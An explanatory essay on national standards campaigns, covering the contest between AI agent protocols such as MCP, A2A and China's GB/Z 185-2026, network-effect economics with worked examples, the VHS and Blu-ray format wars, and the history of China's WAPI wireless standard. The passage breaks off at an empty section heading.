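# National technology standards campaigns and the contest over AI agent protocols

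## What is an AI agent protocol, and what would it mean for a national one to succeed?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools or other systems. For example, a program that searches for flights to Kuala Lumpur, checks them against a budget and buys a ticket is an agent in this sense, but a chatbot that only lists the flights is not. *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (Yang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as usually having a large language model at the core, with memory, some way of planning, and the ability to call outside software and act on the results.

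Most of the outside software an AI agent uses belongs to somebody else, so agents need common rules for dealing with it. An agent protocol is a published set of message formats and rules by which agents reach tools, find other agents, prove identity or hand over work. Companies, most of them American, wrote the most widely used protocols. In June 2026 China announced the release of its own national series, GB/Z 185-2026. Governments have promoted home-grown standards before, for instance in wireless networks and mobile phones, with very mixed results.

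### Booking a trip

Suppose a traveller asks the assistant on their phone to book a flight to Kuala Lumpur and three nights in a hotel, for no more than $900. The airline has an ordinary booking system, while the hotel has its own agent, which handles rates, room requests and changes.

The assistant first has to reach the airline's system. It could operate the website as a person would, which is slow, or use the airline's programming interface, which requires someone to write special code. Before shared protocols, according to Yang and colleagues, each model developer tended to have its own format for calling tools, and each service its own way of receiving calls. Connecting ten assistants to fifty airlines could then take five hundred separate connectors. If all sixty follow one protocol, sixty implementations are enough. The best-known protocol for this is MCP (Model Context Protocol),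 which Anthropic introduced in 2024. The airline offers "search" and "book" as functions, and any assistant that follows MCP can call them.

The hotel is different because it has its own agent. A tool does one defined thing when a program calls it, while an agent takes on a task, chooses its own steps and may ask a question, such as whether the guest wants twin beds. A2A (Agent2Agent), which Google introduced in 2025, covers dealings with agents. Under A2A, the hotel publishes an "agent card". *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes the card as a structured account of what the agent can do and how to reach it. The card sits at a fixed path on the hotel's web address, so an assistant that has the address can find it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), the Linux Foundation body that published the paper and now hosts both protocols, A2A does not cover what the hotel's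 agent does internally, such as which databases it consults and in what order.

Anyone can put up a card with the hotel's name on it, so the agents have to prove who they are. The first stable version of A2A, released in March 2026, added signed cards. A signature lets the assistant check which cryptographic key signed the card and whether anybody has altered it since. The foundation's guide to the protocol calls an unsigned card "a suggestion". Even a valid signature doesn't prove that the key belongs to the hotel, so somebody has to vouch for that. The Chinese series gives the job to registration providers. According to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the "Era of Collaboration"!* (2026), an official explanation of the series, a provider verifies the agent, opens an account for it, assigns it a unique identity code and issues credentials. Both agents must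 then authenticate each other before they exchange anything else, so the traveller's assistant would need a registered identity too.

An agent's identity does not establish what it is allowed to do. The hotel may know that the caller is this traveller's assistant but not whether the traveller agreed to pay for a suite. The request therefore has to include the $900 limit, and the fact that it covers only this trip, in a form the hotel can check. Google Cloud and PayPal are building an extension to A2A for this, called the Agent Payments Protocol. A shopper's agent and a merchant's agent negotiate over A2A, and the extension supplies the authorisation to pay. The Chinese series ties permission closely to identity, with what an agent may do depending on its credentials and on the result of the authentication.

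The last step is to return the result. The hotel may confirm in a second or in a day, so A2A gives each task an identifier that the assistant can use to check progress. Before version 1.0, an assistant that lost the identifier could not find the task again. Now it can request a list of the running tasks it is authorized to see. When the confirmation arrives, the assistant combines the flight and room bookings and reports to the traveller.

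Now suppose that the hotel's agent follows a protocol that the assistant does not support. The flight booking still goes through, but the hotel booking fails as soon as the assistant looks for a card it can read and finds none. Somebody can write a gateway, a program that translates between the two protocols, or the assistant's maker can build in support for both. Either costs money, and translation can lose information. For example, a gateway might pass on the room request but drop the spending limit, which would be worse than having no gateway.

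### How a protocol becomes a standard

*What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* (Sheehan and Feldgoise, 2023) defines technical standards as detailed specifications for building technology so that it performs well enough and connects to other products. Shipping containers stack because their makers agreed on dimensions. Power sockets differ from country to country because nobody reached a similar agreement for them. A protocol is also a specification, but it becomes a standard only when enough people treat it as one, which can happen in several ways.

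One kind of success is wide use. A specification that prevails because most people use it is a de facto standard, and no committee has to approve it. Among agent protocols, MCP has the best claim to that status. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) calls it "the industry standard" for connecting agents to applications, and cites more than 400 million monthly downloads of the software kits developers use to build on it, four times the figure at the start of the year. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own protocol, but growth that large is hard to dismiss.

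A formal standard is one that a recognised standards body has adopted. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), for example, engineers, researchers and sometimes officials argue over proposals in committee until they reach consensus or vote. According to Sheehan and Feldgoise, this takes eighteen months to three years or longer. MCP went through five versions in less than two years. A committee working at the usual pace would risk standardising a version that developers had already abandoned, which partly explains why companies did not start with formal bodies. When formal bodies fail to agree, they may publish several options and leave the choice to the market, as ISO's committee on shipping containers did.

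Industry foundations fall between standards set by use and standards set by committee. A company gives its protocol to a non-profit body whose members, including competitors, develop it together. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation that June. IBM merged a rival protocol into A2A that August, and A2A moved to the AAIF in August 2026. Competitors such as Microsoft have less reason to fear building on Google's protocol once Google no longer owns it.

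A government can also require a standard by law, though most international standards are voluntary. Firms can ignore a voluntary standard they dislike, and Sheehan and Feldgoise regard this as the main protection against bad standards that a country or company has forced through a committee. Products must meet a mandatory standard before anyone may sell or use them. The *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), in AppInChina's translation, divides national standards into mandatory ones, which firms must implement, and recommended ones, which the state "encourages". Under Article 25, nobody may make, sell, import or provide a product or service that fails a mandatory standard.

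The line between voluntary and mandatory standards is somewhat blurred. Under the same law, a Chinese firm must announce which standards it follows, including voluntary ones, and is liable if its products fall short of them, so a voluntary standard binds a firm that has declared it. Regulators in China and the European Union also sometimes write voluntary standards into their rules. A standard's status can change. The Standards Portal's *PRC Standards System* lists the prefixes that show a Chinese standard's status: GB for mandatory standards, GB/T for voluntary ones and GB/Z for guiding technical documents.

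The agent series is a GB/Z, the least binding of these, and no firm has to follow it today. But the Standardization Administration of China plans to make the identity code standards mandatory after pilot users have tested them, according to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026), a bulletin from the European standards bodies' project in China. China issues some guiding documents for technology that is still developing, and SESEC notes that these may later become full national standards. Article 10 of the law limits mandatory standards to purposes such as safety, national security and "the basic needs of economic and social management", but the last phrase is broad enough to cover a register of AI agents.

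Governments have several reasons to care about agent protocols. Sheehan and Feldgoise explain that a company whose patented technology becomes the standard gets a head start and collects royalties, and that a country whose firms hold many such patents gains on a large scale. Royalties probably matter less here than they did for mobile phones, since developers can implement MCP and A2A without paying for them. A standard can also decide who enters a market. SESEC warns European firms that every agent operating in China may soon need an identifier that follows Chinese rules. Identity codes also serve security, because they let the authorities trace what an agent did to whoever registered it. The people who run the register can suspend or revoke an agent's identity, and a government may not want to leave that power to a foreign company. Standards can also bring influence abroad, since a country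 that has bought equipment built to another's standard finds it expensive to change suppliers, and technical choices can carry political values. Sheehan and Feldgoise doubt that China has gained much influence by manipulating international committees, and tentatively judge such attempts rare and mostly unsuccessful.

### What would count as success

People who argue about whether a national standard has "succeeded" often mean different things by the word. This section distinguishes four of those meanings and adds a possible gain that does not depend on the standard winning.

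The least demanding test is publication, which requires only that the document exists and the hotel's programmers can read it. GB/Z 185-2026 has passed this test. But counting published standards or proposals can mislead. The Chinese government pays firms for each proposal they submit to international bodies, and Sheehan and Feldgoise report that this has produced a flood of poor ones. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations body for telecoms, still publishes standards, though many companies have stopped following them.

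Implementation means that products support the standard. The makers of the hotel's booking software and the traveller's phone both build in the protocol. Law can achieve this almost unaided, for example by banning the sale of phones that lack a certain feature.

Law cannot so easily get the protocol used within China, with assistants completing real bookings over it because the hotel and the traveller prefer it. The hotel's software might support the Chinese protocol perfectly and still take every booking over A2A. This gap between what a product can do and what people do with it matters a good deal in the history of WAPI, the wireless security standard that China issued in 2003.

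Adoption abroad without compulsion is harder still. An example would be a hotel in Kuala Lumpur that is free to choose among protocols and picks the Chinese one. Chinese railway companies that offer financing and construction as a package often require Chinese standards, and a country that accepts has shown that it wanted a railway, not that it wanted the standard. A condition attached to a loan counts as compulsion here, but a low price does not. Chinese law does little to spread standards abroad, since Article 26 leaves the technical requirements for exports to the contract between buyer and seller.

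Finally, a campaign may build domestic industry even if its standard loses. Firms learn to design equipment, file patents and argue in standards committees, and they keep those skills for the next round of standards. The usual example is TD-SCDMA, the 3G mobile standard that China promoted and China Mobile operated from 2009. This gain is the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe how the same firms would have done without the campaign.

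The figures that each side publishes do not directly measure success on any of these tests. For example, a hotel group in Hangzhou could join the AAIF, set up an automatic test that downloads the MCP software kit every night, and register an agent with a Chinese provider to receive an identity code. Over a year, the group would add one to a membership list, 365 to a download count and one to the tally of issued codes, even if its agent never booked a room.

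The real numbers have the same weakness. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026) put the AAIF's membership at 247 organisations in August, with Alibaba among the new members. The MCP project's own blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported close to half a billion downloads a month in July. On the Chinese side, providers had issued just over 2,000 identity codes by late July, according to the business news outlet Yicai's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026). Comparing downloads with codes doesn't show which side is ahead, because one machine may download the same software many times, while a code belongs to a single agent that may handle many bookings or none.

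Membership is an even worse guide, because a firm can join both sides. *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (Ma, 2026) reports that Huawei helped to draft the Chinese series and was among its first pilot users. Huawei also joined the Agentic AI Foundation as a Gold member in February 2026, according to the foundation's announcement that month. To see where Huawei stands, one has to look at what its products do. The foundation reports that Huawei has made A2A the protocol between Celia, the assistant in its operating system, and the agents inside other companies' apps, and that Tencent's WeChat is connecting to phone assistants in the same way. A2A, which came from Google, is therefore being implemented in China and starting to carry real traffic there.

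China's industry ministry says that MCP and A2A have not produced an international consensus and do not fully meet industry's needs, and it offers the national series as the remedy. The American protocols have more users, but the Chinese government can make parts of its series compulsory at home. The outcome depends on which of these advantages has more influence over the protocols agents use, in China and elsewhere.

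## Why do some standards win and others disappear?

Economists worked out most of the theory of standards contests in the 1980s, with telephones, computers and video recorders in mind. Such products become more useful to each user as more people adopt the same standard, which is called a network effect. A telephone, for example, is useless to someone who knows nobody else with one. Network effects can let a worse product beat a better one, though economists still disagree about how often that happens.

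*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) presented one of the first formal models of network effects. These effects can be direct, as with telephones, or indirect, as when a popular computer attracts more software. In the model, a buyer values a product at r + v(y), where r is what the product is worth to that buyer without a network and v(y) is the value added by a network of y users. Each extra user adds some value, but less than the one before. The buyer chooses the product whose value most exceeds its price.

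Buyers have to choose before they know how large each network will be, so y is a guess at its size. Katz and Shapiro looked for outcomes in which buyers guess correctly, and found that the same costs and tastes can lead to several, including some where one firm has the whole market and others where several firms share it. If buyers expect a firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and as a result it does dominate.

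### A worked example

Suppose a hotel group is choosing an agent protocol. A protocol's yearly value to the group is its stand-alone worth plus ten times the share of the group's partners it can reach. The incumbent has a stand-alone worth of 2 and reaches 80% of partners, so its value is 2 + 8 = 10. A newcomer has better identity checks and a stand-alone worth of 4, but it reaches only 20% of partners, so its value is 4 + 2 = 6. The group picks the incumbent, although the newcomer has twice the stand-alone worth.

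With a share s, the newcomer is worth 4 + 10s to each user, while the incumbent is worth 2 + 10(1 − s). The two are equal when s is 40%. Below that, everyone who chooses afresh picks the incumbent, and the newcomer's share shrinks further. Above it, they pick the newcomer, and its share grows. Economists call this tipping. Each user would get 14 if everyone used the newcomer and 12 if everyone used the incumbent, but a group that moves alone drops from 10 to 6.

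Expectations can substitute for actual users. If hotel groups expect the newcomer to pass 40% soon, they have a reason to choose it now. This is why firms in a standards contest court early customers and try to look like the likely winner, as Farrell and Simcoe (2011) describe in *Four Paths to Compatibility*. A government that announces a future mandate may move the market in the same way before any law takes effect.

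The result depends heavily on the value of 10 assigned to reaching every partner. If that value were only 5, the threshold would fall to 30%, and if it were 2, the newcomer would win from any starting share. The value is hard to measure in real markets because a popular product may simply be a good one. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a long review of the field, cites an estimate that the value of the installed base made up as much as 30% of the price of the leading spreadsheet in the late 1980s. It also cites evidence that network effects in the adoption of personal computers were strictly local. Local effects matter for the example because a protocol with 20% of the world's users may reach nearly all the partners of a hotel in one city.

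### Hesitation and lock-in

The incumbent also benefits from its installed base, the users and equipment already committed to it. Existing users face a switching cost, which for the hotel group might include rewriting software and retraining staff. If that cost is equivalent to 2 a year, they will move only when the newcomer's share passes 50%, although new users, who have nothing to replace, will still join at 40%. A switching cost of 2 also cancels the gain from everybody moving together.

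Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, found that when users have to switch gradually, a market may stay with an old standard even if switching would leave users better off overall. This "excess inertia" arises because the first people to switch bear most of the burden of being incompatible with everyone else. A market can also switch too readily, which they call "excess momentum", because people who switch don't count the loss to those they leave behind. In the example, every remaining user loses 1 for each tenth of the partners that leaves the incumbent. Farrell and Saloner also found that a temporary price cut can keep a rival out permanently.

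Buyers sometimes wait when standards compete. Farrell and Simcoe cite research showing that the announcement of DIVX, a rival disc format, temporarily slowed the adoption of DVD, and that a contest between two types of 56K modem probably delayed purchases. AM stereo radio stalled in the United States after the government declined to choose among the competing systems. The government did choose a standard for colour television, but black-and-white sets could not show the new broadcasts. Regulators soon replaced that standard with one that worked on the sets people already owned.

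Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, asked how one technology first comes to dominate a market. Suppose neither protocol has any users yet, and hotel groups with different tastes choose one at a time, in random order. If the first dozen happen to prefer the same protocol, even groups that would otherwise choose its rival may join it because of its lead. If the groups had chosen in a different order, the other protocol could have won. Arthur concluded that a market can lock in to a less efficient technology, and that nobody could predict the result from supply and demand alone.

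Arthur also found that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily undo lock-in. In the hotel example, a subsidy could work, but the government would have to pay each user of the newcomer a little more than 4 a year at first, and could stop once the newcomer's share passed 40%. Arthur's technologies, however, improve as more people adopt them, so the gap and the cost of closing it may grow while officials prepare the subsidy.

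### How often does the worse standard win?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argue that the literature on network effects has greatly overstated the problem, because ownership and contracts can deal with many of these effects. If somebody owns the newcomer in the hotel example, the owner can pay the first users for the 4 they lose by joining early, then recover the money through higher prices once the market has tipped. This argument is weaker for an open protocol that nobody charges for, since there is no later income to repay the early losses. A government could bear those losses instead, but it might not back the better protocol.

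The best-known dispute is about the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that it became dominant partly through accidents, such as a skilled typist winning a prominent contest on a QWERTY machine, and that it survived even though other designs were better. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that the evidence for the main alternative, the Dvorak keyboard, is mixed and suggests an advantage of perhaps a few percent. If the gain is that small, trained typists have little reason to switch.

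Farrell and Klemperer answer that this does not explain why new typists, who have nothing to relearn, also choose QWERTY. If QWERTY slows typing by 5% and a typist spends a fifth of the working day typing, a beginner who chooses it must value using the common keyboard at 1% of earnings or more. Liebowitz and Margolis do not concede the speed disadvantage that this calculation assumes. However, QWERTY has persisted, with minor variations, across many languages and through large changes in the machines. If network effects were negligible, it would have to be remarkably good in all of those settings, which is hard to believe.

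Nobody has settled this question, partly because, as Farrell and Simcoe note, it is hard to find cases where chance alone gave one technology an early lead. But both sides' views suggest that a new protocol only about as good as the incumbent has little chance unless something other than users' preferences is pushing it. Liebowitz and Margolis find that software succeeds when its measured quality is higher, while the lock-in theorists think that even higher quality may not be enough.

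### Gateways and dual support

A newcomer can connect to the incumbent's users, for example through a gateway, instead of drawing them away. If a two-way gateway preserves a fraction q of the value of a direct connection, the newcomer is worth 6 + 8q and the incumbent 10 + 2q, so the newcomer wins when q exceeds 2/3.

A perfect gateway adds 8 to the newcomer's value and only 2 to the incumbent's. Katz and Shapiro found the same asymmetry in their model, where firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility even when society would gain from it, while firms with small networks tend to favour it even in some cases where its costs exceed its benefits. When Atari built a converter so that its customers could play Nintendo's games, for example, Nintendo blocked it by asserting rights over an encryption chip in each new game.

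Gateways also have technical problems. Device drivers, which translate between an operating system and hardware such as printers, are reputed to be the most common cause of system failures. Farrell and Simcoe think a common standard may work better where traffic is heavy. A single number for quality also doesn't show what a gateway loses, so one that drops the traveller's spending limit might still score well on q.

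The alternative is dual support, which means building one product that works with both standards. Economists call this multi-homing, and shops do it when they accept several kinds of payment card. In the example, a hotel group that supports both protocols reaches all its partners and keeps the newcomer's better features, so it gets 4 + 10 = 14, minus the extra cost k of running both. The incumbent alone gives it 10, so it adds the newcomer only if k is below 4.

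Now suppose that the law imposes a penalty p on any firm that does not support the newcomer.

| What the group supports | Value without the law | Value with the law |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent only | 10 | 10 − p |
| Newcomer only | 6 | 6 |
| Both | 14 − k | 14 − k |

The group will now add the newcomer if k is below 4 + p. If k is 6, for example, it would not add the newcomer voluntarily but would do so under a penalty of 3. It would drop the incumbent as well only if the penalty exceeded 4 and the cost of running both exceeded 8. The penalty makes running only the incumbent less attractive, but it doesn't make running only the newcomer more attractive, so a mandate tends to produce support for both standards rather than replacement of the incumbent.

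This could change once every firm at home has complied. A hotel group with only domestic partners could then reach all of them through the newcomer, and would save k by dropping the incumbent. But if 40% of a group's partners are foreign and support only the incumbent, the newcomer alone is worth 4 + 6 = 10 to the group, which will keep both as long as k is below 4. The cost k can also fall over time, as it did in mobile phones once one chip could handle several 3G standards.

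Speed is another reason for governments to prefer a mandate. Farrell and Simcoe describe a 1988 model by Farrell and Saloner in which committees agree on a common standard more often than markets do, but take longer. An authority that imposes a standard can avoid both delay and deadlock. This works best where coordination matters a great deal and the choice of standard matters little, as with the side of the road people drive on. In a technical field, officials may lack the expertise to choose well, and the country may be stuck with a poor standard. European governments succeeded with the GSM mobile standard but failed with the OSI network standards.

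Most of this theory assumes that everyone would prefer a common standard, even if they disagree about which one. *Forking, Fragmentation and Splintering* (2017) uses "fragmentation" for a failure to agree despite that shared preference, and "forking" for cases where some parties want compatibility and others do not. A government that wants its own register of agents may prefer some separation. If so, a cheaper gateway or a better committee would not bring the two sides together.

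### VHS against Betamax

Contests between companies show which advantages tend to matter when no law decides the result. *The Art of Standards Wars* (Shapiro and Varian, 1999) examines past contests to identify the tactics that won them. It emphasises assets including control of an installed base, intellectual property, an early start, manufacturing ability and strength in complementary products, such as films for a video player. However, the company with the early start in home video recorders lost that market.

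Sony introduced Betamax in 1975, and JVC followed with the incompatible VHS in 1976. *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics* (Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom, 1992) reports that Betamax accounted for most video recorders produced up to 1977, fell behind in 1978 and kept losing share. By the mid-1980s VHS had more than 90% of the American market, according to *Case study* (2018), a blog post on the economist Hiroshi Ohashi's research. Sony began making VHS recorders in 1988.

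JVC won largely by recruiting allies. It licensed VHS widely, and Cusumano and colleagues report that its parent company, Matsushita, and most other distributors in Japan, the United States and Europe backed the format. VHS machines were also cheaper, and the first VHS cassettes held two hours, enough for most films, while the first Betamax cassettes held one. Liebowitz and Margolis dispute the popular memory of Betamax as the better product, and the longer recording time of VHS supports their view.

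Network effects were weak at first. Early buyers wanted a recorder mainly to tape television programmes, which they could do whatever their neighbours owned, so the ten in the hotel example was close to zero. It grew when people started to rent films, because rental shops stocked more titles in the more popular format. *Case study* reports Ohashi's finding that the contest was all but over by 1981 or 1982, when these effects strongly favoured VHS. They greatly widened VHS's lead but don't explain how it got ahead. The outcome also varied by country. Betamax was still the winning format in Mexico in 1991, according to a study that Farrell and Klemperer cite.

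Ohashi (2003), in *The Role of Network Effects in the US VCR Market, 1978–1986*, estimated that Betamax would probably have dominated the American market in 1985 if Sony had pushed its machines aggressively at the start. Park (2004), in *Strategic Maneuvering and Standardization*, found that Sony's actual countermoves only temporarily interrupted the rise of VHS. Park's simulations also showed no critical mass beyond which a lead became irreversible. Both results come from simulated histories of one market, so they deserve some caution. The two findings are compatible if early effort counts for much more than late effort, as Farrell and Saloner's work on the installed base would suggest.

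Unlike a video recorder, an agent protocol has little use on its own. A hotel's agent needs other agents to communicate with, so network effects are probably strong from the beginning. A newcomer therefore cannot count on an early period of weak network effects like the one in which VHS caught up with Betamax. JVC shared the VHS technology so openly that it earned little on its investment, according to NYU Stern's teaching case on the contest. That would matter less to a government that wanted influence more than royalties.

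### Blu-ray against HD DVD

The contest over high-definition discs was much shorter. Toshiba put HD DVD players on sale in Japan in March 2006, and the first Blu-ray players followed in June. Each camp promoted its format through its own industry forum, which Farrell and Simcoe cite as an example of how separate committees can entrench a dispute.

In November 2006 Sony launched the PlayStation 3 game console with a Blu-ray player inside. People who bought it for the games became part of the Blu-ray installed base whether or not they cared about films. Microsoft sold an HD DVD drive for its Xbox 360 console only as a separate accessory. In the United States, Blu-ray discs outsold HD DVD discs by roughly two to one during 2007.

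That lead was not overwhelming, and the film studios decided the outcome. Some had supported both formats, which meant producing every title twice. Paramount dropped Blu-ray in August 2007. In January 2008 Warner Bros., the largest studio still releasing films on both, announced that it would drop HD DVD, and about six weeks later Toshiba abandoned the format. A gateway did not help the losing side, because an owner of HD DVD discs could not cheaply convert them for a Blu-ray player.

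The studios thus supported both formats only while each reached customers the other did not and nobody knew which would win. The contest ended quickly because a few companies controlled the films that made either player worth buying. In the contest over AI agent protocols, the closest equivalents are companies whose services almost every agent needs to reach, such as Tencent with WeChat in China.

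## Why did China's wireless security standard fail to replace Wi-Fi's?

In 2003 the Chinese government tried to replace Wi-Fi's security with a national standard called WAPI (WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure) by banning the sale of wireless equipment without it. The government suspended the ban before foreign firms had to comply. In 2006 the national bodies that vote in ISO rejected WAPI as an international standard. WAPI survives in China, mostly as a feature of equipment that also supports Wi-Fi's own security.

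### The weakness in early Wi-Fi

Wi-Fi equipment follows the 802.11 standards of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association based in the United States. Anyone within radio range can pick up the signal, so the devices have to encrypt it. *WAPI* (Gao, 2008), a case study of the dispute, describes the weaknesses of the first encryption method, Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), which used a 40-bit key shared by everyone on a network. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, so a computer testing a billion a second could try them all in under twenty minutes.

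In 2003 the industry introduced a stopgap, Wi-Fi Protected Access (WPA). Its encryption ran on hardware that people already owned and was meant to last five years, according to IEEE 802 (2009), the committee responsible for the 802.11 standards. The IEEE approved the lasting fix, 802.11i, in 2004.

WAPI came a year before 802.11i and addressed real flaws in Wi-Fi's security, but critics suspected another motive. *A New WAPI*, a commentary from March 2006, explains that a country can more easily defend its own standard under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules if the global standard fails to meet a valid local concern. Wi-Fi's flaws allowed China to make that argument.

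### How WAPI worked

Suppose a guest at a Beijing hotel connects a laptop to the wireless network using WAPI. The connection involves three machines: the laptop, the hotel's access point, and an authentication server that both trust. The laptop and the access point each hold a certificate. A certificate is a digital file that links an identity to a cryptographic key and is signed by its issuer.

The laptop joins the network, but the access point blocks everything except authentication messages. The access point sends an activation message, and the laptop replies with its certificate. The access point forwards the laptop's certificate and its own to the server, which checks them and returns a result that the access point passes to the laptop. Each side then knows whether the server accepted the other's certificate, so a thief's fake access point in the same lobby would fail at this stage.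 ISO/IEC's *Specifications for Enhanced Security* (2005), the version of WAPI that China put to the international vote, gives the message formats for these steps.

During this exchange the laptop and the access point agree on a base key. They use it to derive fresh session keys, and the access point then lets ordinary traffic through. A household without a server could start from a shared password instead.

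A block cipher uses the session keys to encrypt data in blocks of fixed size. China's cipher was SMS4, which works on 128-bit blocks with a 128-bit key. The government kept the design of SMS4 secret until January 2006. The text that went to the vote did not require SMS4 and let each country choose its own cipher.

| | WAPI | 802.11i |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity | A certificate that a server checks, or a shared password | Whatever method the network's owner chooses, or a shared password |
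| Cipher | SMS4 in China, secret until 2006; no common cipher elsewhere | AES, a public cipher, in every device |
| Who could build it in 2004 | Designated Chinese firms and their foreign partners | Anyone |
| Older Wi-Fi equipment | No provision in the 2003 standard | Continued support |

WAPI used elliptic-curve cryptography, which has a public and a private key, only to check identities and agree on keys. It encrypted the data itself with SMS4, the same kind of cipher as the AES used in 802.11i, with one key for both encrypting and decrypting. Gao rates WAPI's security above 802.11i's by comparing AES with WAPI's elliptic-curve cryptography rather than with SMS4.

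Chaplin, Qi and colleagues (2005), in *Comments on WAPI*, found defects in the Chinese standard. For instance, when laptops connected directly, they all used the same key and started their packet counters at the same value, so two packets could receive identical encryption. An eavesdropper could then compare the packets and cancel out the encryption. WEP had failed in a similar way. Chaplin and colleagues worked for Intel, Broadcom, Atheros and Symbol, which all had a financial interest in Wi-Fi, but other engineers can check the defects for themselves. They also thought that joint work could fix every problem they listed. WAPI was clearly better than WEP, but there is no good evidence that it was better than 802.11i.

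### The mandate

WAPI began in a state-funded laboratory at Xidian University in Xi'an. *Technical base, interests, and power in the two-level game* (Zhou, 2007), a dissertation based partly on interviews in the Chinese industry, traces WAPI's promotion to IWNCOMM, a company the university set up in 2000 with an investor, Cao Jun. The Ministry of Information Industry formed a working group in 2001 to write the standard, and the Standardization Administration of China published it on 12 May 2003.

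That November the government announced a ban, starting 1 December, on making, importing or selling wireless network products that did not comply, but it soon allowed a transition period until 1 June 2004. Zhou's interviewees thought the agencies behind the order saw it partly as a way to look effective, since approving national standards counted as an achievement for them.

Chinese rules barred foreign firms from the standard's encryption technology, so they had to produce through a Chinese firm that had access to it. Gao counts eleven such firms, Zhou 24, and Cromer (2005), in *China's WAPI Policy*, about two dozen, probably because the counts refer to different dates. IT World Canada's *China grants WLAN technology rights to more companies* names the original eleven, including Huawei, IWNCOMM and Legend (later Lenovo). It also reports that the government had added nine more by early 2004,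 for a total of "around 20", and that any approved Chinese encryption company could still apply. The list presumably reached 24 later.

The Chinese firms received their rights for free, while a foreign firm would have to pay its partner. Many of these partners were also competitors, so a foreign chip maker would have to show its designs to a rival and accept whatever price the rival set, since Chinese firms had no duty to offer reasonable terms.

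### Protest and retreat

The IEEE wrote to Chinese officials in November 2003, admitting that Wi-Fi's security needed work and offering to build WAPI into 802.11i. In January 2004 the Wi-Fi Alliance, the industry group that certifies Wi-Fi products, threatened that its members would stop shipping wireless equipment to China unless the two sides compromised by June. Intel negotiated for some months. An official at the Chinese ministry confirmed to Gao that the Chinese side had asked for higher royalties than Intel would accept, and on 5 April Intel announced that it had no plans to sell WAPI chips.

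American trade associations raised the matter with the US government. In March the Secretary of State, the Secretary of Commerce and the US Trade Representative wrote jointly to two Chinese vice-premiers. *Securing The Future of Wi-Fi*, an industry lobbyist's presentation (Rollins, 2004), reproduces part of the letter. The three officials objected that no other country imposed a particular encryption standard on ordinary consumers, and that forcing foreign suppliers into joint ventures and technology transfer appeared to break China's WTO commitments.

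On 21 April 2004, after trade talks in Washington, Vice-Premier Wu Yi announced that China would postpone the mandate indefinitely. China also agreed to revise WAPI and to take part in international work on wireless encryption. In return, according to Gao, the United States promised to ease some restrictions on high-technology exports and to support China's bid for "market economy status" in the WTO.

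The deadline was then less than six weeks away, and China had almost nothing to sell in place of Wi-Fi. Founder was the only computer maker whose application for certification had succeeded. Two ministry officials told Gao that Founder's access points did not work with existing Wi-Fi equipment and cost too much to make. Gao concludes that the products had no market value.

### The ISO ballot

China next asked ISO to adopt WAPI as an international standard. Adoption would make it harder for foreign governments to call WAPI a trade barrier and might interest manufacturers elsewhere. In October 2005 ISO opened parallel ballots on WAPI and 802.11i under its fast-track procedure, which puts an existing standard straight to a vote. Approval required 75% of the votes cast, excluding abstentions, and two-thirds of the votes of ISO's participating members.

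Voting closed on 7 March 2006. InformationWeek, citing documents obtained by the trade paper EE Times, reported 22% support for WAPI and 86% for 802.11i. Gao gives 8 of 30 votes for WAPI (27%) and 24 of 31 for 802.11i (77%). The two sets of percentages cannot be based on the same votes. InformationWeek's may cover only participating members, but neither source explains the difference. WAPI lost heavily on both counts, but 802.11i passed only narrowly on Gao's. If one supporter had voted against it, its share would have been 74%.

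China called the process unfair from the start. The United States refused visas to three of the five Chinese delegates to a meeting in Florida in November 2004, where both proposals were due to be discussed. At the next meeting, in Frankfurt, the organisers took WAPI off the agenda on procedural grounds, and the Chinese delegation walked out. During the ballot, the IEEE circulated detailed arguments against WAPI, and some voting members complained of intense lobbying.

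After the vote, the Chinese working group alleged that the IEEE and Intel had conspired to mislead the voters. InformationWeek's *China Group Claims 'Conspiracy' Behind WLAN Security-Standard Defeat* reports that the group offered 49 pieces of evidence. The Standardization Administration appealed to ISO in April and May, alleging intimidation and threats by the IEEE.

Some of these complaints have support. The visa refusals were real, and the members' own comments confirm the lobbying. But after the worst of the procedural trouble, ISO agreed in May 2005 to evaluate the two proposals side by side. The evidence for a conspiracy is much weaker. Grimes, in *More WiFi*, could not determine which "dirty tricks" China's official news agency meant.

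The members who voted against WAPI gave technical reasons. Some objected that a closed group had developed it and had not disclosed the security algorithms, so nobody could rule out a hidden way into encrypted messages. Others pointed to its incompatibility with 802.11i and earlier Wi-Fi. The IEEE 802.11 Working Group (2005) had made similar points in its comments to voters, noting that WAPI and 802.11i changed the same clauses of the base standard in contradictory ways, so members could approve at most one. It also objected that WAPI removed WEP, which would put over 200 million existing devices outside the standard.

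China responded to the objection about secrecy by saying that WAPI defined only the connection between the cipher and the rest of the system, and that the SMS4 cipher was for use in China. This partly answered the objection, but if each country chose its own cipher, a laptop from one country and an access point from another could both comply with the standard and still fail to connect. China declassified SMS4 in January 2006, while the ballot was open, but the text being voted on still did not include a cipher that every device had to support.

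At a follow-up meeting in Prague in June 2006, the IEEE repeated its offer to combine the two technologies, but the Chinese delegation accused it of manipulating the vote and walked out. Gao describes the meeting as one to analyse the ballot, while Grimes describes it as a hearing of China's appeal. ISO published 802.11i as an amendment to its wireless standard the same year.

The unfair treatment that China could document may have lost it some votes, but fairer treatment would probably not have raised its support from 27% to 75%, especially since the main technical objections were accurate.

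### What became of WAPI

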